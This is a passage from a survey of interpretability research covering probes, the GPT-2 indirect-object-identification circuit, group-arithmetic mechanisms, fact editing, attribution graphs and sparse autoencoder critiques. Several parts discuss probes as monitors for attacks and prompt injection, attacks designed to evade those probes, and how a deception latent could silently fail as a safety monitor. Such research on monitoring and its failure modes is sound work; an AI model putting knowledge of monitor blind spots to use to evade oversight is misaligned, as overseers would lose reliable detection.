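The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over every token. Suppose an attack takes up 1,000 tokens that score 5 each, in a prompt with 899,000 harmless tokens that score −1. The average is about −0.99, so the prompt looks harmless. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which here would be 5. Kramár and colleagues could also solve the problem by training a probe on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive.

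They had no comparable remedy for disguised attacks, although the language model missed a fifth of those too. The best arrangement let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had a lower overall error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

Other probes vary widely in how accurate they remain when inputs change. In the price experiment by Huang, Tao and colleagues, a new currency format reduced a good probe almost to guessing. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved a standard probe from one collection of maths problems to another without changing the model. The probe scored only 63.0, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. A version that describes activations by their similarity to reference examples scored 75.3.

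Other results are more encouraging. The probe in *Legible Failures* (2026) detects when a model confuses which fact belongs to which person or thing. On all six models, it still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did after changes to the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting material. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to detect when a model has read instructions that an attacker planted in its input. The probes transferred well between English and Chinese, and scored at least 0.956 out of 1 against attacks designed to evade them. These scores measure how well a probe ranks cases, so they don't show how many attacks it would miss at a fixed threshold.

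Probes are thus still used as detectors that need little compute, but researchers have had to refine the claim that they generalise. Whether they do depends on their design and on what their training data covered. Hardware settings can also matter indirectly. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that changing the numerical precision or the number of requests processed together hardly affected a probe's result on a fixed text. But the same changes can alter the text a model writes, so a monitor that reads that text may give a different result for the same request.

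## Circuits

An accurate probe shows that a network holds some information, but not where the information came from or how the network uses it. Researchers look for circuits to answer those questions. The most studied circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name "Mary".

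They measure how strongly the model prefers the right name by the logit difference,

LD = log [ P(Mary) / P(John) ].

In GPT-2 small, the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one averages 3.56, which typically makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The model gives the right name the higher probability in 99.3% of the sentences.

### Working backwards from the answer

Wang and colleagues traced the answer backwards with path patching, which changes what one component sends to another without changing its other direct effects. They took the replacement values from sentences of the same form that use three unrelated names and so have no single right answer.

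1. They first looked for heads that affect the output directly. Three heads in late layers strongly favoured the right name. These "name movers" gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average and copied whichever name they attended to.
2. Next they looked for heads that determine where the name movers look. Four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for subject) read from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name. When the researchers patched them, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John".
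3. Then they asked how these four heads detect the repetition. Two heads look from the second "John" back to the first, and two induction heads look at the word just after the first. Both pairs mainly pass on a position. Changing the position information had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, but changing the names and keeping the positions had less than 8%.

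The circuit therefore finds the names, rules out the repeated one and outputs the other. It has 26 heads of seven kinds. The remaining kinds are heads that prepare the text for the induction heads, heads that lower the score of the name they attend to, and "backup" name movers. Wang and colleagues found the backups when they knocked out all the name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backups had taken over.

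Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should make it prefer the wrong name more often. With such a sentence, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. These results confirmed a specific prediction, though they conceded that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit.

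### What a faithfulness score measures

To score the circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values from the sentences with three names and computed

faithfulness = 100% × (average LD of the circuit) / (average LD of the full model).

The circuit's average was about 3.10, for a faithfulness score of 87%. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the answer, scored about as well. Because faithfulness did not distinguish the two circuits, the researchers also removed the same groups of heads from the circuit and the full model to see if they still behaved alike. The circuit and model did behave alike when the groups were chosen at random. But a deliberate search found groups whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the circuit's average, which means the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

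The 87% also depends on the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They rescored the IOI circuit in several ways. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the word positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model does. Some other combinations of choices gave scores below zero.

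The faithfulness score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.5, or 80%, while averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. On the real data, averaging percentages also gave higher scores, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model well on average but often not on a particular sentence. Odd scores also occur outside IOI. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reported faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another, where 1 means a perfect match.

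Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer with a known program to show that the problem is not only noisy measurement. The program computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x, and one of its connections carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing that connection's value with one from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the program. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not when its value is replaced with one from another input. Similarly, zero ablation of GPT-2 small tests whether a circuit can work out that a name should come next, while mean ablation leaves that ability untested. Researchers have to specify the task before anyone can judge whether a circuit performs it.

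*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single score with formal tests. The tests check whether a circuit does as well as the full model, whether the rest of the model retains any relevant information once the circuit is removed, and whether the circuit has unnecessary connections.

| Circuit | As good as the model | Nothing relevant outside | Nothing unnecessary |
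|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built in by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year than the one given | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The first test is very strict. A circuit passes only if it outscores the model about half the time, so one that kept 99% of the model's score on every prompt would fail. The third test is more informative, because it showed that Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of those in the years circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. On less strict tests, the IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

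These results refine the claim that the 26 heads produce most of the behavior, but they refute the idea that the heads form the complete and minimal mechanism. Wang and colleagues had themselves reported that the circuit failed their hardest tests.

### The same steps in other tasks and models

A circuit for one kind of sentence in one old model would be of little use if every task and every model had its own. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found every component of the original IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium, with small differences. Wang and colleagues had suspected from a preliminary look that the heads in that model behaved in a more complicated way.

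They then studied a task with no obvious resemblance to IOI. The prompt lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 mattered for both. In both tasks, the model detects a repeated word and name movers copy the answer. But in the colour task, other heads direct the name movers' attention towards the right answer, whereas in IOI they direct it away from the wrong one.

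GPT-2 Medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The S-inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of suppressing the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in IOI, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads also changed as the IOI circuit predicts. This is unusually strong evidence for a circuit, because the intervention was new and nobody had used the task to build the explanation.

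Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the circuit through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. Individual heads changed roles during training. In the smallest model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The three steps of the algorithm stayed the same, and the heads that act directly on the output accounted for more than 70% of the relevant effect throughout. The 160-million-weight model performed the task without the heads that look from the repeated name to its first occurrence, and heads that lower the score of repeated words helped in Pythia although they had hurt in GPT-2. All the models came from one family, and Tigges and colleagues warned that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions.

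Researchers have therefore kept the claim about the algorithm, while a claim about a numbered head holds only for one model at one moment. Later work also depends on the circuit. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) used it to check whether a new method could separate the pieces of information that Wang and colleagues had said the heads pass along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) assumed the published roles of the heads were correct to test a theory of why networks seem to repair themselves after an ablation. If the roles were wrong, both tests would need redoing.

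However, researchers cannot assume that a circuit will carry over. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected heads on symbolic prompts and found that they also had an effect on the same problems in ordinary language. Both versions ended in a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads may weigh the evidence in both or only help produce the "yes" or "no".

### Eighty-five circuits for one small task

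Agreement between studies would mean less if their methods would also have accepted many other circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough that they could try every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly when run on their own. Each circuit had an average of 536 valid interpretations, meaning ways to assign a logical operation to each neuron.

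Some of these explanations conflict. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then combine the results. Méloux and colleagues also started from two such algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm requires. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. Larger networks allowed more explanations, and choosing the simplest still left more than one.

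Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations. That gives some hope for language models, which have to fit many abilities into the same weights. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These results show that passing the usual tests does not single out one explanation. It is still unknown how many explanations a circuit like IOI has, because nobody can enumerate the alternatives in GPT-2.

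### The dispute over group arithmetic

Researchers have made headway on this problem of rival explanations in one area. The work began when Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The network first memorised its training examples and only much later learned to add pairs it had not seen, a delayed improvement called grokking.

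They found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a few frequencies k, it represents a and b by the sines and cosines of 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, combines them with the trigonometric identities taught in school, and gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), added up over the frequencies.

A 12-hour clock shows why this works. For 10 + 5, the right answer is 3. With frequency 1, 3 scores cos(360°) = 1, but its neighbour 4 scores cos(330°), or about 0.87, which is close to the right answer's score. With frequency 5, the right answer still scores 1, but the neighbour scores about −0.87. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for the neighbour.

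The network used five frequencies, and this formula accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. Removing those frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The network built the mechanism gradually during training, and the sudden jump in accuracy came later, while it was discarding what it had memorised.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the account. Addition on a clock is one example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five cards. Mathematicians can represent each operation g by a matrix ρ(g), so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. For a clock, the matrices are rotations. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks look up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them, and score each answer c by

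trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹),

which is largest when c is the correct combination. Applied to a clock, this gives the cosine formula again. In a network trained on the cards, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and using only that part of the scores cut the error by 70%. Which representations a network learned varied with the random seed, so Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general method but not the particular circuits.

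*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Stander, Yu and colleagues, studied the same kind of network on the same group and described a different algorithm. In a simplified version, suppose rearrangement b moves the card in position 1 to position 4, and a moves whatever is in position 4 to position 3. Doing b and then a therefore moves the first card to position 3. Of the 120 rearrangements, 24 do that, and together they form a set called a coset. By combining enough facts of this kind, a network could identify the answer without multiplying matrices.

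Chughtai and colleagues' evidence could not rule out that the network was keeping track of cosets rather than multiplying matrices. The functions that record where a card goes are, apart from a constant, combinations of the entries of one of the two representations they had found, so their measurements of the weights would be much the same in either case.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. The networks combine the matrices with a small set of vectors that the matrices only reorder. For five cards, these vectors can be pictured as five arrows, one per card, and rearranging the cards rearranges the arrows in the same way. A neuron that uses one of these arrows depends only on where one card goes, so the matrices and the cosets describe the same computation.

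Wu and colleagues then turned their explanation into a compact proof, with advice from Jason Gross, who had worked on such proofs for the networks that pick the largest number. For 45% of the networks they trained on the five-card group, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and ran about three times as fast as checking every input. For the other 55%, the explanation may be incomplete or the bound may be too loose. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. Their explanation keeps the claim that representations matter and refines the account of what the network does with them.

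This line of work has continued. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews findings that changing the training settings can produce different circuits even for plain addition, and argues that these circuits share a more abstract algorithm. Earlier studies had found that networks trained to multiply seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that this apparent messiness came from analysing multiplication with a tool suited to addition.

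In arithmetic modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A network can therefore multiply by adding exponents. With the matching tool, the paper found a few clean frequencies, much as Nanda and colleagues had for addition.

Researchers could make this progress because the setting is so favourable. There are only 14,400 pairs of five-card rearrangements, so they can check every input, and they can train as many networks as they like. Mathematicians worked out group theory long ago, so the candidate explanations are precise enough to compare and even to prove things about. Researchers have none of these advantages when they study a large language model answering questions about the news, and no comparable theory lists the algorithms it might use.

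Two lessons do carry over. Rival teams should test their explanations on the same network, using measurements for which the explanations predict different results. And a mechanism may seem too complicated to understand only because of how the researcher chose to describe it.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers have often judged an explanation of a large model by whether it lets them change the model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model stores a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They added random noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring the output of blocks of neurons in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject, was especially effective at recovering the correct answer.

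They concluded that these blocks act as a memory and designed an editing method to match. If k is the list of numbers that stands for the subject, and a weight matrix W turns it into the stored fact Wk, an editor can replace that fact with a new one, v. In its simplest form the edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k).

Then W′k = v, and the output for any list perpendicular to k stays the same. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the researchers had found where the model stores facts.

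If tracing finds where a fact is, edits should work best in the layers where tracing gives the strongest signal. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found no useful relation between signal strength and edit success when the aim was to replace one fact with another. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing did not place the fact, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results did. In one variant of the task, tracing had some relation to success, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

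This refuted the claim that causal tracing shows where to edit. The middle layers may still play a part in recalling facts, since an edit can override information without touching the place it came from. Orgad and colleagues rated fact editing highly for its practical use, and it deserves that rating even though its success is poor evidence for the theory that inspired it.

### An intervention that works for the wrong reason

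Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) offered an explanation of the mismatch in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* They studied patching that changes activations along only one direction. Researchers usually find this direction by training it to have the desired effect on the output, and Makelov and colleagues showed that this can produce an illusion.

Suppose a network has two internal numbers, x₁ and x₂. The first records whether the answer is yes, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second controls the output, but it is always 0 on ordinary inputs. The pair is therefore (0, 0) for a "no" input and (1, 0) for a "yes" input. If we patch the "no" run along the diagonal, halfway between the two axes, we copy over the part of (1, 0) that lies in that direction, which turns (0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because the patch has used information from x₁, which has no influence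 on the output, to activate a dormant pathway through x₂. This makes the diagonal seem to carry the answer. Patching x₁ alone or x₂ alone would change nothing, which would show that the diagonal result is misleading.

Makelov and colleagues found the effect in real models, on IOI and factual recall, and showed that it is closely related mathematically to edits like those of Meng and colleagues. A successful edit may therefore work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use for that fact. Makelov and colleagues also gave an IOI example in which subspace patching did identify the right subspace, because they knew from the earlier circuit analysis where to look.

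Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the method for finding such directions, replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it could include explanations that everyone would accept. They also argued that some of the examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions, and that an explanation which predicts and controls the model is still useful. Méloux and colleagues consider the debate resolved once each side states its goal. That works for someone who only wants to steer a model, but not for someone who claims to have found the variable that the model itself uses, because the dormant pathway makes that claim false even though the intervention works. This refutes the claim that a successful subspace patch is enough to locate a variable, but researchers still use the method with extra checks.

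### Attribution graphs and a shared benchmark

Wang and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one narrow task. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic automated much of the process and applied it to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the model's blocks of neurons, using features that are easier to interpret, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed, so that each feature's direct effect on a later one is its activation multiplied by a constant. The software draws the largest effects as an "attribution graph".

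In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas between the question and the output, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". They tested this intermediate step on the original model because the graph describes a substitute, and the original may not perform the same computation.

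The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so showing that a mechanism is general takes further work. And because the method takes the attention patterns as given, it can't explain why a head attends where it does. That was the most interesting part of the IOI circuit, in which four heads shift the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Circuit tracing was also among the tools that barely helped GPT-5.1 predict the behaviour of models with hidden rules. It is too early to say whether most claims based on these graphs will survive, since few outside teams have tried to refute them.

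Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that addresses Furman's complaint that the field had no shared measure. It covers four tasks, including IOI, and five models. One part scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for finding where a model holds a given variable. Methods that estimate each connection's importance from gradients did well at finding circuits, as did methods that learn which connections to keep. The best method for finding variables was the trained search for directions, a method Makelov and colleagues had criticised. SAE latents did no better than ordinary neurons.

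A benchmark like this makes it harder for a weak method to gain acceptance through attractive examples. It can't settle what a good circuit is, though, because its circuit scores still depend on the choice of ablation, and a method could get the top score by exploiting that choice. The dormant-pathway problem also limits what a high score for finding variables can show.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) identifies another gap in the usual scores, which don't measure whether a circuit explains a model's mistakes. The standard measure for IOI rewards a circuit for preferring the right name, so a circuit could score well by correctly answering sentences that the model gets wrong. Such a circuit wouldn't explain why the model fails. The paper starts from the heads that Wang and colleagues published and adds or removes parts based on how well the circuit's answers agree with the model's.

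## Sparse autoencoders

A circuit is easier to trace when each of its parts represents one thing, and many neurons don't. Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the hope of finding better parts, but within about two years their own tests, often on SAEs they had built, had contradicted much of what they had hoped for.

### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For each dictionary entry φᵢ, the encoder computes a strength from the network's activations h,

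αᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ),

where training sets the weights eᵢ and the constant bᵢ. The decoder adds up the entries in proportion to their strengths. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which is to minimise the average of

loss = |h − (α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)|² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + …).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises large strengths, and the constant λ sets how much that matters.

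Suppose h is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild h exactly as 3 times the first entry plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so if λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, and training favours the single entry. Reducing its strength to 4.95 lowers the loss further, to 0.4975, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error. SAEs with this penalty therefore understate the strengths of their latents. Some later designs instead limit the number of active latents, such as TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

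The example also shows how an SAE could mislead. Perhaps the network stores "red" along the first axis and "triangle" along the second, and handles them separately. If red triangles are common, the dictionary with the lowest training loss may include an entry for "red triangle", even though the network doesn't use that combination as a unit.

### What the early papers claimed

Bricken and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Cunningham and colleagues reported similar work on small language models the same year. Some latents responded to DNA sequences and others to legal terms.

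Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). The largest of their three dictionaries had 33.5 million latents, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). Some latents seemed to respond to security flaws in code, flattery, deception or power-seeking. When Templeton's team held one of these latents at a chosen value, the model's output changed in the way the latent's description suggested. The published examples were selected successes, and the team tuned the values by hand. They also expected that a full list of the model's features would be orders of magnitude longer than theirs.

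People discussing such results often conflated three claims: that humans can interpret the latents, that they are the units the network computes with, and that they are useful. Each claim needs its own evidence. A latent can have a clear description but play no part in the network's computation, and such a latent can still be useful as a warning signal, just as a probe can.

### Readable latents in random networks

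Nobody can inspect millions of latents by hand, so researchers score them with tests based on the one Bills and colleagues developed for neurons. The score measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where that latent is active.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They also trained SAEs on copies of the models whose weight matrices they had all replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the largest model, latents from the random copies scored about as well on automated interpretability metrics as latents from the trained network. Scores were near chance only in a control where the network received new random noise in place of a word each time the word appeared.

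A likely reason is that text is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given sentence, and a random network may pass that structure on. A latent that responds to a single word is also very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where each p is one token's share of the latent's total activation. The entropy is 0 bits if the latent responds to one token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In trained networks the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there stood for more abstract things. In the random copies it tended to stay low. Training did make a difference, then, but the usual readability score missed it.

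In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared a trained one-layer network with a random one as a control and found a clear difference in readability scores. Heap and colleagues also found that the gap between trained and random networks was wider in their smallest models. The early check was sound, but its result did not hold for larger networks.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE rather than the network. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In one control, every dictionary entry stayed fixed at a random direction while the rest of the SAE trained normally. In a looser control, the entries could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. The team tested causal editing as well as readability. For example, they transferred some of the latent values for "Tokyo" into a sentence about Paris and checked whether the model changed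 the country without also changing the language spoken there.

| Measure | Fully trained | Entries near random | Entries fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.62 |

On readability, the SAE with near-random entries scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

The near-tie thus holds mostly for the looser control, which restricts the entries less than it seems to. Activations in this model are lists of 2,304 numbers, and in a space that large a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction that matters. An entry of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can therefore still learn a good deal, reaching a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The editing result also depends on one layer, since Shi and colleagues note that trained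 and control SAEs all scored near 0.5 at the other two sites. Even so, a score that hardly changes when every entry is largely random can't show that the entries are right. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the scores and say explicitly that they are not a verdict on SAEs.

Some tests do distinguish learned dictionaries from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study of a transformer trained on chess games, in which researchers used SAE latents to reconstruct the board. The reconstruction scored 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for a random transformer. Linear probes on the trained network reached 0.98, so the SAEs had recovered some, but not all, of the information about the board. In another study, an SAE with fixed random entries did much worse than trained SAEs at controlling the IOI circuit in GPT-2. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures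 how many of the latents before a block of neurons affect each latent after it. These connections were substantially sparser in trained networks than in random ones.

The claim that people can read many latents still holds, but these controls refuted an inference people drew from it, that a dictionary with readable latents must have captured something the network learned.

### Latents that split and latents that go silent

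One latent in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. If latents are the network's own units, the larger dictionary should keep the old ones and add more. Cunningham and colleagues found latents for the apostrophe in different contexts and interpreted them as finer units. That may be right, but the training objective can also produce splitting on its own. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two features, each a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best two-latent dictionary.

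*A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) described a different fault. Suppose a network has one direction for "begins with S" and a perpendicular one for the word "short", and both are present at strength 1 whenever "short" appears. Two latents that match these directions have strengths that add up to 2. If the "short" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reproduce both alone with a strength of √2, about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is smaller. The "begins with S" latent then doesn't activate on "short", although it still does on most other words that begin with S.

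"A is for Absorption" reports that in Gemma 2 2B, a latent for a specific word can take over the role of a more general one. A latent that looked like a good detector of words beginning with S did not respond to "short", but a latent for that word did. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed a probe's direction for the letter S from the "short" latent's dictionary entry. Average absorption rates reached about 35% in some dictionaries and were higher in wider and sparser ones. These rates depend on thresholds the researchers chose, and the tests on real models covered only spelling.

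Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use latents as safety monitors. A latent for deception could appear to work perfectly on every example a person inspects but fail to activate on one common kind of deception, because a more specific latent activates instead.

Leask and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a complete set of units that can't be broken down further. They took latents from a large dictionary that resembled nothing in a smaller one trained on the same activations. Adding these to the smaller dictionary cut its reconstruction error by about 10%, so it was incomplete. They then trained a second SAE on the 49,152 entries of a GPT-2 dictionary. It accounted for 55% of the variation among the entries, using only about four of its own latents for each, so many of the original latents seem to be combinations, as a "red triangle" latent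 would combine "red" and "triangle". In this second experiment, they did not check what the network does with the entries.

### The same data, a different dictionary

Retraining gives a more direct test. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize similarity, once using encoder weights and once using dictionary entries. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

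An SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them with a second SAE. For a smaller SAE on Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1, yet its closest match in the other SAE was almost unrelated.

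The overlap was higher for SAEs with the older penalty on activation strengths than for TopK SAEs. It also rose with longer training and fell as dictionaries got bigger. The drop in bigger dictionaries counts against the idea that larger SAEs converge on the truth. Leask and colleagues had earlier found 94% agreement between two runs, but they used only 3,072 latents and a looser criterion.

Later work gives a reason not to dismiss the whole dictionary. According to Shi and colleagues, a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that reappear across runs carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable latents had weak effects individually, and as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space in each run. Different SAEs may divide up the same information differently.

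Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four designs each reproduced 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but another design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features while still reproducing about two-thirds of the variation. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The artificial data lacked the patterns in which real features occur together.

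### When the training choices show up in the results

An SAE also reflects its training text. Kissane and colleagues (2024) identified a refusal latent using chat-formatted text, and Lee and colleagues report that it did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model. Refusal is a well-studied behaviour with a known direction, so researchers knew what to look for. Someone who had used only web text could still have concluded that the model had no unit for refusal.

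The clearest case of a training objective creating an apparent discovery involves crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two models at once. Lindsey and colleagues (2024) used one to compare models before and after further training. Each latent has one dictionary entry per model. If the entry is long for one model and close to zero for the other, the latent seems to represent something that only the first model has.

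A follow-up by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2025) traced some of these exclusive latents to the penalty. The original penalty on a latent of strength α was α(a + b), where a and b are the lengths of its two entries. When both lengths are 1, a shared latent has a penalty of 2α. Two exclusive latents that do the same job, one for each model, have the same total penalty, so the objective doesn't discourage the split. If the penalty is α√(a² + b²) instead, the shared latent's penalty falls to about 1.41α, while the exclusive pair's total stays at 2α. The exclusive latents disappeared from the experiment when this penalty was used.

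The exclusive latents were also active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were polysemantic. The researchers reproduced this pattern in a toy model when the dictionary was small, but not when it was large enough. They did not estimate how many of the original exclusive latents were artefacts. A revised crosscoder could still pick out the expected difference between models. A follow-up reported the fault within about a year, and the idea of comparing models this way survived.

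### Better designs

Supporters of SAEs reply that many of these faults come from particular designs. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, which discourages absorption because the general latents have to work without the specific ones. On SAEBench, a benchmark that compares more than 200 SAEs, Matryoshka came first on five of eight measures, and it was the only design in which absorption did not get worse as the dictionary grew.

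But Matryoshka was also one of the designs that recovered fewer than 10% of the features in the realistic version of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. SAEBench also has problems. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 audit by Chanin in which 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored better on one of the benchmark's measures than a dictionary made of true features with exactly the right strengths.

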